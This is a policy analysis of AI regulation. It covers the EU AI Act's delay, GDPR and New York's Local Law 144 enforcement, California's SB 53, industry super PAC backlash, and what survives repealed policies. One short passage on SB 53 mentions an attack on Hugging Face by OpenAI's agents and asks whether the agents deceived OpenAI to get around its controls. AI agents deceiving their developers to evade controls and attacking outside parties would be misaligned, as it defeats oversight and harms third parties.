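An exemption for older systems raises it too. High-risk systems on sale before the duties begin don't have to comply unless their makers significantly change the design, and companies can go on selling new units of the same model. The original Act had a similar exemption, but the Omnibus moved its cut-off date to December 2027 along with the duties. Systems launched during the extra 16 months can now stay outside the rules for years. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.)

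Suppose companies replace or significantly redesign a system after four years on average. Over the ten years from the original start date, the rules would have covered few systems at first and most by the end, equivalent to 6.3 years of full coverage. The later start reduces this to 5.1 years, a loss of 19 per cent. Because each level of coverage now arrives 16 months later, the delay in effect removes the last 16 months of the ten years, when the rules would have covered nearly all systems.

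The delay also showed that deadlines can move. A 30 per cent chance of another one-year postponement would add 3.6 months to the expected delay and 3 percentage points to the simple 13 per cent loss. If companies also prepare late because they expect a reprieve, and first-year compliance is 30 points lower as a result, the loss grows by another 3 points. The total is then 19 per cent, before allowing for repeal or older systems.

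The loss is smaller if the duties would have achieved little when they were due to start in August 2026. If missing standards and authorities would have held the benefit to 40 per cent of its normal level during the 16-month delay, the delay removed only 5 per cent of the ten-year total. Better standards could make up for that by raising the benefit by about 6 per cent in every remaining year. If the duties would have worked at full strength from the first day, the increase would have to be about 15 per cent, which is much harder to believe.

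How much the Act loses to delay depends on whether officials use the extra time. Under the preamble, the Commission should have standards and guidance ready "in due time", but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. Some of the guidance isn't due until September 2027, three months before the duties start. An evaluator could check in mid-2027 whether the standards exist and whether governments have staffed their authorities. If not, the chance of a second postponement should rise well above 30 per cent.

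For now, a loss of 5 to 20 per cent seems a fair range for the listed uses. The delay also postponed companies' compliance costs, so the net loss is smaller if those costs are high.

The loss for the whole Act depends on what a person values in it. If the high-risk duties lost 13 per cent of their value, as the simple estimate has it, someone who places 70 per cent of the Act's value in those duties would put the overall loss at about 9 per cent. Someone who places 10 per cent there, and most of the rest in the rules for general-purpose models, would put it at about 1 per cent. For the second person, the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit matters more than any change legislators made to the timetable.

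## How wide is the gap between passing a technology law and enforcing it?

The AI Office has had its powers to enforce the EU's general-purpose model rules for only four months, so older technology laws are a better guide to how much a rule protects people in practice. Two with useful records are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data and has applied since May 2018, and New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that screens job applicants and has applied since July 2023.

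An evaluator can divide the implementation gap into six parts:

- regulator readiness: the staff, money, expertise and powers the regulator has when the duties begin
- cases opened, compared with the complaints that people make
- cases decided, and how long they take
- penalties collected, which can be far smaller than penalties announced
- compliance: the share of covered companies that do what the text requires
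- change in the harm itself, such as fewer biased rejections

Multiplying all six figures would be a mistake, because the first four describe the regulator and only the last two describe what the public gets. Ireland has collected about 0.5 per cent of its GDPR fines, and including that figure in the multiplication would put the regulation's value at almost nothing.

*Direct Democracy, Indirect Results*, by Gerber, Lupia and McCubbins, models why a measure that voters approve may have little effect. In the model, legislators first write instructions for carrying out the measure, which can require all, part or none of the change. The agency then delivers anything between the old policy and those instructions. On a scale where the old policy is 0 and the new one is 100, if legislators stop at 60 and the agency would have gone to 80, the result is 60. Multiplying 60% by 80% would give 48, which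 is too low.

They concluded that under normal conditions officials' own preferences, rather than the text, determine what happens. Their model deals with ballot measures, whose sponsors often have enemies in government, so it may be too pessimistic about laws that legislators wrote. But officials can also suspend laws written by legislators. In April 2026 a federal judge stayed enforcement of Colorado's original AI Act at the joint request of xAI, the Justice Department and the state's attorney general, according to The National Law Review's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). All three expected legislators to change the law.

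### Eight years of GDPR in Ireland

When a company operates in several EU countries, the data protection regulator in the country of its main European base usually leads any case against it. Google, Meta and TikTok have their main European bases in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission handles many of the largest cases for the whole EU.

The commission received 16,160 new cases in 2025, up 45 per cent in a year. Mondaq's *A Record-Breaking Year* reports that 3,385 entered the commission's complaint-handling process and that the commission concluded 2,569 complaints. The commission also finished four large inquiries. These totals are a poor guide to how technology companies behave, because 42 per cent of complaints concerned people's requests to see their own data, and many of those grew out of workplace or financial disputes. Cross-border complaints are more relevant. Mondaq's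 *The Data Protection Commission’s 2025 Annual Report* reports that the commission concluded 208 of these as lead regulator, but *A Record-Breaking Year* gives 208 as the number received.

Large cases are slow. In September 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Google €403 million for processing users' location data unlawfully and unfairly. It had opened the investigation in 2020 (The Irish Times' *Irish data protection watchdog fines Google €403m over GDPR breaches* (2026)), after complaints dating back to 2018 (The Irish Times' *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026)). Google had changed several of its practices by the time it was fined. This is only one case, but the eight years from complaint to decision are longer than the critical period many people expect for AI.

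The EU adopted a regulation in November 2025 to speed up cross-border cases. From April 2027 the lead regulator will normally have 15 months to propose a decision, with up to 12 more for the most complex cases. Even the longer limit would have ended the Google investigation years sooner. The deadlines don't bind the courts, though, where most of the unpaid fines are held up.

| Year of fine | Imposed by Ireland | Collected by January 2026 | Share collected |
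|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | €785,000 | €75,000 | under 10% |
| 2021 | €225m | €800,000 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | just over €1bn | €17m | 1.7% |
| 2023 | €1.55bn | €815,000 | 0.05% |
| 2024 | €652m | €582,500 | 0.09% |
| 2025 | €530m | €125,000 | 0.02% |

The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports these figures. Irish law bars the commission from collecting a fine until the courts have heard any appeal, and companies have appealed in most of these cases. Many appeals depended on a dispute over WhatsApp at the EU's Court of Justice. By September the commission had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, and companies had paid barely €20 million (The Irish Times, *Why it may take years for Google to pay*, 2026).

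Unpaid fines may still be collected, and the commission told the newspaper that it considered none of them uncollectable. If a company pays in full five years late and owes no interest, the delay saves it about 18 per cent of the fine's value, at a discount rate of 4 per cent a year. Courts can reduce a fine by much more. In 2020 a court in Bonn cut a €9.55 million German fine on the telecoms company 1&1 to €900,000. It is not yet known how often courts will cut the big Irish fines, so it is hard to say how much those fines should deter companies.

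Ireland also accounts for much of the European total. European regulators imposed about €1.2 billion in fines in 2025, according to a survey by the law firm DLA Piper reported in TechRadar's *EU issued over €1.2bn in GDPR fines in 2025*. Ireland's €530 million fine on TikTok was 44 per cent of that. The largest GDPR fine is still the €1.2 billion Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023, and technology giants account for nine of the ten largest. One regulator's budget and one country's courts therefore determine much of what the regulation costs the biggest companies. The Irish commission has asked for an extra €10 million to hire staff.

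### What companies did before anyone paid

Companies began to change their behaviour long before the first large fine. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied which outside technology suppliers, including trackers, more than 27,000 leading websites used. In the week after GDPR began to apply, sites cut the number of suppliers they used for EU visitors by 15 per cent. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of 2018, but a drop persisted among advertising suppliers, the category regulators had examined most closely.

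This pattern fits poorly with the usual assumption that compliance starts low and rises, as LEEP assumed for lead paint in Malawi. Companies may be most cautious when a law is new and nobody knows how strictly regulators will apply it, then relax if regulators do little.

Some changes lasted longer. Mert Demirer and three colleagues compared European firms with similar American ones and found that, two years after GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26 per cent less data and did 15 per cent less computing. They estimated that GDPR had made data about 20 per cent more expensive on average. These findings are evidence that the law had an effect, and they also indicate its cost, but they don't show how much of the discarded data would have harmed anyone.

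GDPR seems to have hurt smaller developers badly. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store and concluded that the law drove out about a third of them and halved the number of new ones. Some of the apps that left may have been intrusive or barely used. Websites in the supplier study were also more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, which raised the market share of Google and Facebook.

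Other governments also copied GDPR. Brazil passed a data protection law modelled closely on it in August 2018, less than three months after it took effect and well before anyone could have judged GDPR's enforcement.

### Local Law 144

A New York City law passed in 2021 requires employers that use certain hiring and promotion software to have it independently audited each year for racial and gender bias, publish the results and notify applicants. It doesn't forbid biased software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection postponed enforcement twice, until July 2023.

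The department wasn't ready to enforce the law. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), its commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the previous mayor's administration had given it no new resources for this work. The department had received few complaints.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (5 per cent) had posted an audit and 12 a notice. The students may have missed some, because employers could send notices privately and often put the documents where they were hard to find on their websites.

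The true compliance rate is unknown, because employers largely decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if the software's output outweighs every other factor or overrides human judgement, or if the employer relies on nothing else. Two firms could therefore use identical software and have different duties. In what the study calls "null compliance", a missing audit might mean that an employer broke the law, used no such software or had decided that its software didn't count. Researchers contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them.

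An evaluator can still put limits on the compliance rate. Of the 267 employers, 5 per cent posted an audit. If half of the 267 used covered software, about 10 per cent of those users complied. If one in five used it, the rate is 26 per cent, and if one in ten used it, the rate is 52 per cent.

Between July 2023 and June 2025 the city department reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors later looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They also made test complaints by phone to the city's information line, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law. The 32 companies had at least published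 something, so they were probably among the more compliant.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look for violations that no one had complained about. They say the law permits proactive checks, whereas *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate proactively.

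Enforcement could now improve for political reasons. Under a new mayor and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, the city plans to add 71 posts to the department's 450 and has set up a 36-person division of data scientists, technologists and economists, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash under the city's delivery-worker laws. This shows that the department can secure a large settlement when it chooses to, but the case wasn't brought under Local Law 144.

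Even full compliance might do little for applicants. The city's guidance lets a software vendor pool data from many employers, and *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) warns that this obscures differences between jobs. If software accepted 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women for one job, and the reverse for another with the same number of applicants, the pooled audit would show both sexes at 40 per cent despite the large gap in each job.

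Even so, Connecticut's 2026 AI law bases its rules on hiring software partly on Local Law 144 but replaces the audits with notices, according to The National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

### California's first year

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's and Illinois's frontier laws don't take effect until 2027, so only SB 53 could have been enforced this year. No fine under it had become public by early December.

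Outsiders would have trouble noticing a violation, since incident reports to the state are confidential. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties. The best-known accusation came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's own safety framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and read the disputed passage more narrowly. The problem resembles the one in New York, except that here companies also write the rules they interpret.

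The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July is a harder test. It caused no known injuries, so it would be reportable mainly if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. The public can't tell whether OpenAI filed a report or the state asked for one.

### Obedience without penalties

Disclosure can work without an active regulator when readers know who must publish, where to look and what to do with the information. Local Law 144 failed on all three counts. None of the 13 distinct audit reports that the researchers found explained enough to help an applicant decide whether to apply. SB 53 does better because it covers a few famous companies that researchers and journalists already watch, and its definition of who is covered doesn't depend on how a company describes its own decisions. A published safety plan is also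 easy to find. It is harder to tell whether staff follow the plan, so the law relies heavily on its protection for whistleblowers.

Lawsuits are a second route, although they usually rely on older laws. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 39 employment disputes involving algorithms. The federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission obtained $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup in 2023 over software that discriminated by age. A private bias case against the software company Workday began the same year and is still going. Drivers who challenged their removal from Uber lost because a court enforced an arbitration clause, so access to court matters as much as the strength of a case.

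The threat of lawsuits can also discourage companies from publishing their audits. Local Law 144 itself gives applicants no right to sue, but a published audit could become evidence in a discrimination case. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Of 386 measurements in the published reports, only nine fell below the four-fifths ratio that American regulators use as a warning sign, although auditors said many tools on the market would fail it. A company that published nothing faced a theoretical maximum fine of $547,500 a year. If it put its chance of paying that at 2 per cent, the expected cost was about $11,000, possibly much less than the expected cost of publishing a bad result. Legislators could have reduced this problem by protecting companies that publish honestly, though that would have disadvantaged applicants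 who might sue.

Caution is the third reason companies obey a law that nobody seems to be enforcing. It is strongest when the maximum penalty is large, the company is prominent and the law is new. GDPR allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, so even a small chance of the maximum fine is worth avoiding. SB 53's penalties are too small to deter the largest AI developers, which probably worry more about their reputations or provoking a stricter law.

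### A range for the enforcement factor

The estimate of a win's value includes an enforcement factor, which is the share of the law that is enforced. For a law like Local Law 144, which covers many companies and leaves them to judge whether they are in scope, the compliance limits above run from 10 to 52 per cent. If a third of the published audits are defective, which is a guess, the range falls to 7 to 35 per cent, with 17 per cent if one employer in five uses covered software. Nobody has measured compliance with the whole of GDPR. Firms made large changes but regulators were slow to follow up, so a factor of 40 to 70 per cent seems reasonable.

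The table scores each part of SB 53, starting from the points that its provisions earned under the balanced weights. It leaves out the 3 points for penalties to avoid counting them twice. The scores are judgements.

| Part of SB 53 | Points | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and descriptions of outside testing | 16.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Incident reports and ban on misleading statements | 8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
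| Whistleblower protection | 7 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Enforcement factor** | **31.5** | **33%** | **63%** | **85%** |

The choice between these precedents greatly changes a valuation. The earlier ten-year example had 2.6 effective years left before discounting for weak enforcement. An enforcement factor of 17 per cent would reduce that to 0.4 years, and a factor of 63 per cent would reduce it to 1.6 years.

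The factor should also change as evidence arrives. From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the first summary lists no incidents, after a year that included the Hugging Face attack, either the definition of an incident is too narrow or companies aren't reporting. Cutting the second row's middle score from 0.5 to 0.2 in response would lower the factor from 63 to 55 per cent.

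## Do early AI safety laws provoke a costly backlash?

The backlash argument is that an early win can mobilise opponents who then block or undo more than the win achieved. This could happen even if the law itself stays in force and companies obey it, because the opponents may defeat other laws.

An early AI safety law has provoked a damaging backlash only if opposition has grown, the law caused the growth, and the growth changed what legislators, governors or voters did. Growth alone is weak evidence, because an industry can become more political for reasons unrelated to any safety law. Even opponents whom a law did provoke do little damage if they keep losing. The law is worse than no law only if the backlash does more harm than the law does good.

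### Did opposition grow?

In 2024 the opponents of California's SB 1047, including OpenAI, Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, mostly wrote letters, lobbied and argued in public. The legislature passed the bill despite their opposition, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

By August 2025 the opposition also had a way to influence elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, became the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's network, which did not exist in 2024, told NOTUS (2026) that it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its main committee reported raising $50.3 million in its federal filing, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). The tracker Citation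 Needed counted $80.8 million raised by the network's super PACs, but the network also has a nonprofit arm that doesn't have to name its donors.

*AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reported that super PACs funded by Meta were also prepared to spend $65 million on state candidates, and that Meta and Google had together created a $10 million committee for California.

Supporters of regulation raised comparable sums. Public First, a group led by two former members of Congress, had raised $80 million by June 2026, half of it from Anthropic. It spent more than $63 million over the whole campaign, against at least $54 million by Leading the Future, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Counting only the industry's money would greatly overstate the advocates' disadvantage.

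### Did the laws cause it?

The super PAC Leading the Future launched a month before Newsom signed SB 53, so his signature can't have prompted the launch. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Colorado had enacted its AI Act in 2024, so either could have contributed. The group began its campaign against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, in November 2025, a month before Governor Hochul signed the act. The act better explains why the group targeted Bores than why it was founded.

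The network's stated motive does involve state laws. Its spokesman Jesse Hunt told Jenkins that AI policy belongs at the federal level and is hard to manage "on a state-by-state basis in piecemeal fashion". But of the 131 state AI laws that a technology trade group counted for 2025, only California's and New York's dealt mainly with catastrophic risk from the most advanced models, so companies would have complained about a patchwork of rules even without those two.

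The AI industry also had a model to copy in Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent heavily in 2024, including more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. Congress then became friendlier to crypto, and AI investors could hope for the same result. Many of the same donors fund both crypto and AI committees, and their interests go well beyond AI safety. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), a campaign group, traced most of the money in eight of these committees to a handful of connected donors. AI companies also had far more revenue and investment to protect in 2026 than in 2023.

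The change of president explains at least as much of the White House's opposition as early state safety laws do. Trump revoked Biden's AI order before any state had a frontier safety law in force, and his 2025 action plan made deregulation its first priority, as KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) noted.

SB 1047 complicates the argument because it never became law. If the fight over it persuaded investors to organise, the backlash came from proposing a strict bill and would have happened whether or not Newsom signed it. Evaluators should therefore count that backlash against the campaign for SB 1047 rather than against SB 53, which the industry resisted less. A weaker bill may provoke less backlash, so an evaluator who has already discounted SB 53 for dilution should not also assume that it provoked as much hostility as SB 1047.

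### The race against Alex Bores

Bores ran for the US House in a safely Democratic district in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and groups favouring AI safety spent more than $19 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher by about 39 per cent to 35, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

It is unclear whether Bores lost because of the attack. When Leading the Future entered the race, he had a 10 per cent chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi, and Lasher had 61 per cent. The day before the vote, Bores was at 31 and Lasher at 68. Bores gained more than his rival while under attack, helped by national news coverage and a larger sum from his supporters. Lasher also had endorsements from Hochul and the retiring congressman, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.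 In his victory speech, Lasher promised not to take direction from AI companies on either side.

The $19 million is a cost of the backlash whatever the attack achieved, because supporters could have spent it elsewhere. Any estimate that credits the RAISE Act with Bores's later prominence should also count it.

### What the money bought in November

Most of the congressional candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many of them were in safe seats. NDTV Profit counted 41 of its 48 candidates as elected, with two races still open, against 10 of Public First's 17. In one of the open races, in Mississippi, the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith later lost (Ellis, 2026, in *The Lost Seats*). The Intercept's analysis of federal records, summarised by HR NEWS, found that the two largest AI networks put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

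The industry did badly in closer races. South Carolina's Republican senator Darline Graham lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points, despite $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, 2026). Byron Donalds won Florida's governorship with more than $2 million in support from the same network, then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose.

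Election results are a poor measure of intimidation, though, because they don't show when a legislator quietly decides not to file a bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, argued that the network wanted to stop lawmakers "sticking their necks out" on AI safety (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Friendly members of Congress can also help the industry block federal bills, although under the Senate's 60-vote rule, a law overriding the states would need 60 votes too.

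Four authors of state AI bills were on ballots in 2026, and only Bores lost.

| Author | Bill | What happened to the bill | 2026 election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores, New York | RAISE Act | Signed, then weakened | Lost a US House primary |
| Scott Wiener, California | SB 1047 and SB 53 | First vetoed, second signed | Won a US House seat |
| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | 2024 AI Act | Replaced by a weaker law | Won a US House seat |
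| Doug Fiefia, Utah | HB 286 | Died in the state House | Won a state Senate seat |

Four sponsors are too few to establish a rate, and Public First helped two of them, Wiener and Rutinel. Still, the sponsors fared better than their bills, and the only evidence here that sponsoring such a bill ends a career is one narrow defeat.

### Utah's HB 286

Utah's bill closely resembled the California and New York laws but added child-protection plans for chatbots. The House committee voted on 27 January 2026, and the White House called the bill "unfixable" in a one-sentence memo dated 12 February (White House's *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026)).

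The memo can't fully explain why the bill died. PRIA's *Utah H.B. 286* says the House "circled" the bill, or set it aside on the floor, on 5 February, a week before the memo. The House struck the bill's enacting clause on 6 March. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill died in the Senate, but the Better Utah Institute's tracker shows that it never got there.

Private pressure may have come before the memo. According to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, White House officials spoke to Fiefia several times in the weeks around it and urged him to drop the bill. The House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood federal concerns about states legislating on national security. Meanwhile, the House passed another of Fiefia's bills, on companion chatbots (Cabrera 2026, *As White House blocks Utah AI bill*).

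The same thing happened in two other Republican states, Nebraska and Tennessee. Their bills began as versions of the California and New York laws, and legislators narrowed both to chatbots after White House officials intervened. Tennessee's sponsor told a committee that he had amended his bill at the White House's suggestion, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In all three states the administration resisted general rules for frontier developers, while narrower chatbot rules kept advancing. These cases are the best evidence that opposition changed outcomes, but much weaker evidence that earlier laws caused the opposition, because an administration committed to deregulation would probably have objected to the bills anyway.

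Fiefia then challenged a sitting Republican senator, Dan McCay, and won the June primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of HB 286. A political consultant quoted in Utah News Dispatch's *Unpacking Utah’s primary upsets* (2026) thought Fiefia had simply outworked McCay. Utah voters were also angry about a proposed data center, which helped unseat the Senate president that day.

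### Signs of overreach

Heavy-handed opposition can help the people it targets. In March, more than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states (Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026)). Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI employees protested over the Bores race. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson that he would not give again. The industry's spending had also made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

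November's exit polls also suggest that opposing AI rules has become riskier for politicians. Two thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23 per cent of voters in the same poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor. According to other reports, the question also covered AI, which makes these figures hard to interpret.

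Data centers raise different worries from those behind SB 53. In August, two researchers asked 1,000 Americans why they opposed having one nearby. The most common reason, given by 28 per cent, was the environment, and only 13 per cent expressed broad distrust of AI and its industry (Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*). Opponents of data centers were more likely to back Democrats even after the researchers controlled for party and ideology. But the poll can't show that data centers changed their votes. Other worries, such as the economy, ranked higher, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms.

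Some developers have also moved closer to the laws' supporters. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First is the clearest case. OpenAI has endorsed the framework that California, New York and Illinois share, even though its president funds the main opposition. But support for mild laws is weak evidence of how companies would respond to another bill like SB 1047.

### Putting backlash into an estimate

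The state AI law in the ten-year example yields 4.6 counterfactual years at a hazard rate of 10 per cent. If the win provokes opponents who raise the law's own hazard rate to 13 per cent, the law yields 4.0 years. An evaluator who based the 10 per cent on the record of recent AI laws, including Colorado's, has already counted some backlash and should not raise the rate to account for it.

A backlash can also make later laws elsewhere less likely. If each of those laws would be worth the same 4.6 years, a win does net harm only when it prevents roughly one of them on average, for example by cutting the chances of five bills by 20 percentage points each.

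Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee are the obvious candidates for such losses. If each original bill had an even chance of passing without White House pressure, and the California and New York laws caused a fifth of that pressure, the expected loss is 3 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 of a law. This estimate may be too high, because the bills copied those laws and might not have existed without them. Illinois also enacted a law based on the same template, with audits added. If California and New York deserve a third of the credit for it, that gain offsets the expected loss.

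The table combines the possibilities. All its inputs are invented, and "laws elsewhere" means equivalent laws gained or lost because of the win.

| Response to the win | Probability | Hazard rate | Laws elsewhere | Value in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging backlash | 35% | 13% | −0.2 | 3.1 |
| No effect | 40% | 10% | 0 | 4.6 |
| Opponents overreach | 25% | 8% | +0.1 | 5.6 |
| **Expected value** | | | | **4.3** |

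Backlash therefore reduces the win by about 7 per cent in this example. If backlash were certain and led to the loss of 0.4 of a law elsewhere, it would reduce the win by more than half. A federal ceiling on state rules would be the most damaging outcome because it would affect every state at once. The high-loss ceiling removes 54 per cent of SB 53's value. If provoked opponents made it five percentage points more likely, SB 53 would lose another 2.7 per cent, and each similar law would lose about as much.

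### Evidence that would settle the sign

The most useful test would compare states where a frontier bill narrowly passed with states where one narrowly failed, as Freitas-Groff did for referendums, and track lobbying, donations and later bills in both groups. There are far too few such bills today, but lobbying records could help sooner. If companies' lobbying spending jumped in the months after each bill was signed, but not in states without such laws, the laws probably caused some of the increase.

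The 2027 legislative sessions will offer a way to test whether industry spending intimidates legislators. Researchers could compare the number of frontier AI bills filed in states where the industry spent heavily with the number filed in similar states where it did not. Fewer bills in the first group would suggest that the spending deters legislators, even if the industry's candidates lost. The comparison would have to account for party control, since Democrats now control six more state governments than before the midterms, according to Lau and colleagues.

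An early sign could come from Utah, where Fiefia will be in the state Senate and has said that AI regulation will continue. If he files the bill again and it passes despite White House opposition, the defeat of HB 286 will look like a one-year delay. Leading the Future also plans to spend in the 2028 elections (UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*). As of June 2026, Bores was the only candidate it had opposed. If it opposes the sponsors of bills that pass in 2027 but not the sponsors of failed bills, that would be much better evidence that passing a law provokes the attack.

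## What value remains after an AI policy is reversed?

A veto, revocation or repeal leaves an AI policy without legal force, but some of its value can remain, mainly through precedent, norms and personnel. Legislators may still copy its text, companies may keep promises they made while it stood, and the people who worked on it may use their skills elsewhere.

Residual value usually adds a modest amount. In the earlier ten-year example, a state that passes an AI law can expect to spend about three of the ten years without it. If the repealed law still delivered 10 per cent of its yearly effect in those years, the win would be worth 4.9 counterfactual years instead of 4.6. At 30 per cent it would be worth 5.5. An evaluator who expects the old text to help legislators pass the law again should raise the catch-up rate instead of adding residual value for that effect, because doing both would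 count it twice.

### Precedent: the 10^26 threshold

The reporting duty in Biden's order ended when the order was revoked, but American legislators have kept using its threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model.

| Text | Date | Threshold | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | More than 10^26 operations | Revoked, January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | February 2024 | More than 10^26, or similar capability | Vetoed, September 2024 |
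| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | In force since January 2026 |
| Utah's HB 286 | January 2026 | At least 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Died, March 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | More than 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Not yet law |

California Senate Judiciary Committee staff wrote in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) that the bill used the same threshold as the reporting requirements in Biden's order. The order covered clusters that could perform 10^20 operations per second over networks faster than 100 gigabits per second, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), and SB 1047 used both figures in its definition of a computing cluster. All five texts also count "integer or floating-point operations", the unit in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023).

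The later bills borrow more from California. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 counts the computing used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model) towards the total. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act repeat that rule almost word for word. The industry encouraged this kind of copying. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a June proposal by OpenAI for "reverse federalism", which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

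But the idea of a threshold came from experts. In July 2023, three months before the order, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested exempting models trained with less than a set amount of compute, and gave 10^26 operations as an example. Staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and several research centres helped write the paper. Other experts proposed 10^27, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, and the EU chose 10^25. SB 1047's drafters could have heard the idea directly, since the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill.

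Without Biden's order, California would probably still have used a computing threshold, but perhaps a different one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) predicted that such thresholds might spread because they offer regulators an "easy" solution, which they would do with or without the order. The order deserves credit for giving legislators a common number, which has some value because a company can check once whether several laws cover it.

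Anderljung and colleagues warned that better algorithms would let developers get more capability from the same amount of computing, and proposed that a formula could lower the threshold over time. But the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives would let the responsible official only raise the threshold, never lower it. If algorithms keep improving, some dangerous models may fall outside the definition.

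### Norms: from pledges to duties

In July 2023 seven AI companies promised Biden's White House that they would test their models before release, among other things. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These pledges had no legal force, so Trump had nothing to revoke. Their value depends on whether companies keep them.

Voluntary practice can make a law easier to pass, because a company struggles to call a requirement impossible when it already does what is required. Supporters of SB 1047 used this argument. Safe Secure AI's campaign page *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* pointed out that many leading developers already did similar testing and that the White House pledges and Biden's order called for it. In Utah, the announcement of HB 286, published by Utah Policy as *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation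 to protect children and public*, similarly argued that most AI companies had promised to write safety plans but the state did not require them to.

SB 53 made the practice mandatory. The largest developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" and update it every year, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Safety plans account for 15 of the law's 34.5 points under the balanced weights. If half of that value would have existed anyway because companies kept their pledges, the law adds only 7.5 of those points, and the other 7.5 come from the norm.

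Norms erode too. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, Semafor reported that the company had rewritten its safety policy to drop the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 was already in force but did not prevent the change, because companies largely decide what their plans contain. Utah's bill and the FRONTIER Act would have left the same gap, since both let a developer make major changes to its plan if it publishes a justification within 30 days.

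Publishing a plan takes little effort, whereas pausing could make a company lose its place among the leaders. Evaluators should therefore expect norms to preserve easy practices better than ones that could set a company back. Listing the promises in each framework once a year and noting which are gone is more useful than counting the companies that have a framework, because a company can drop promises and still have one.

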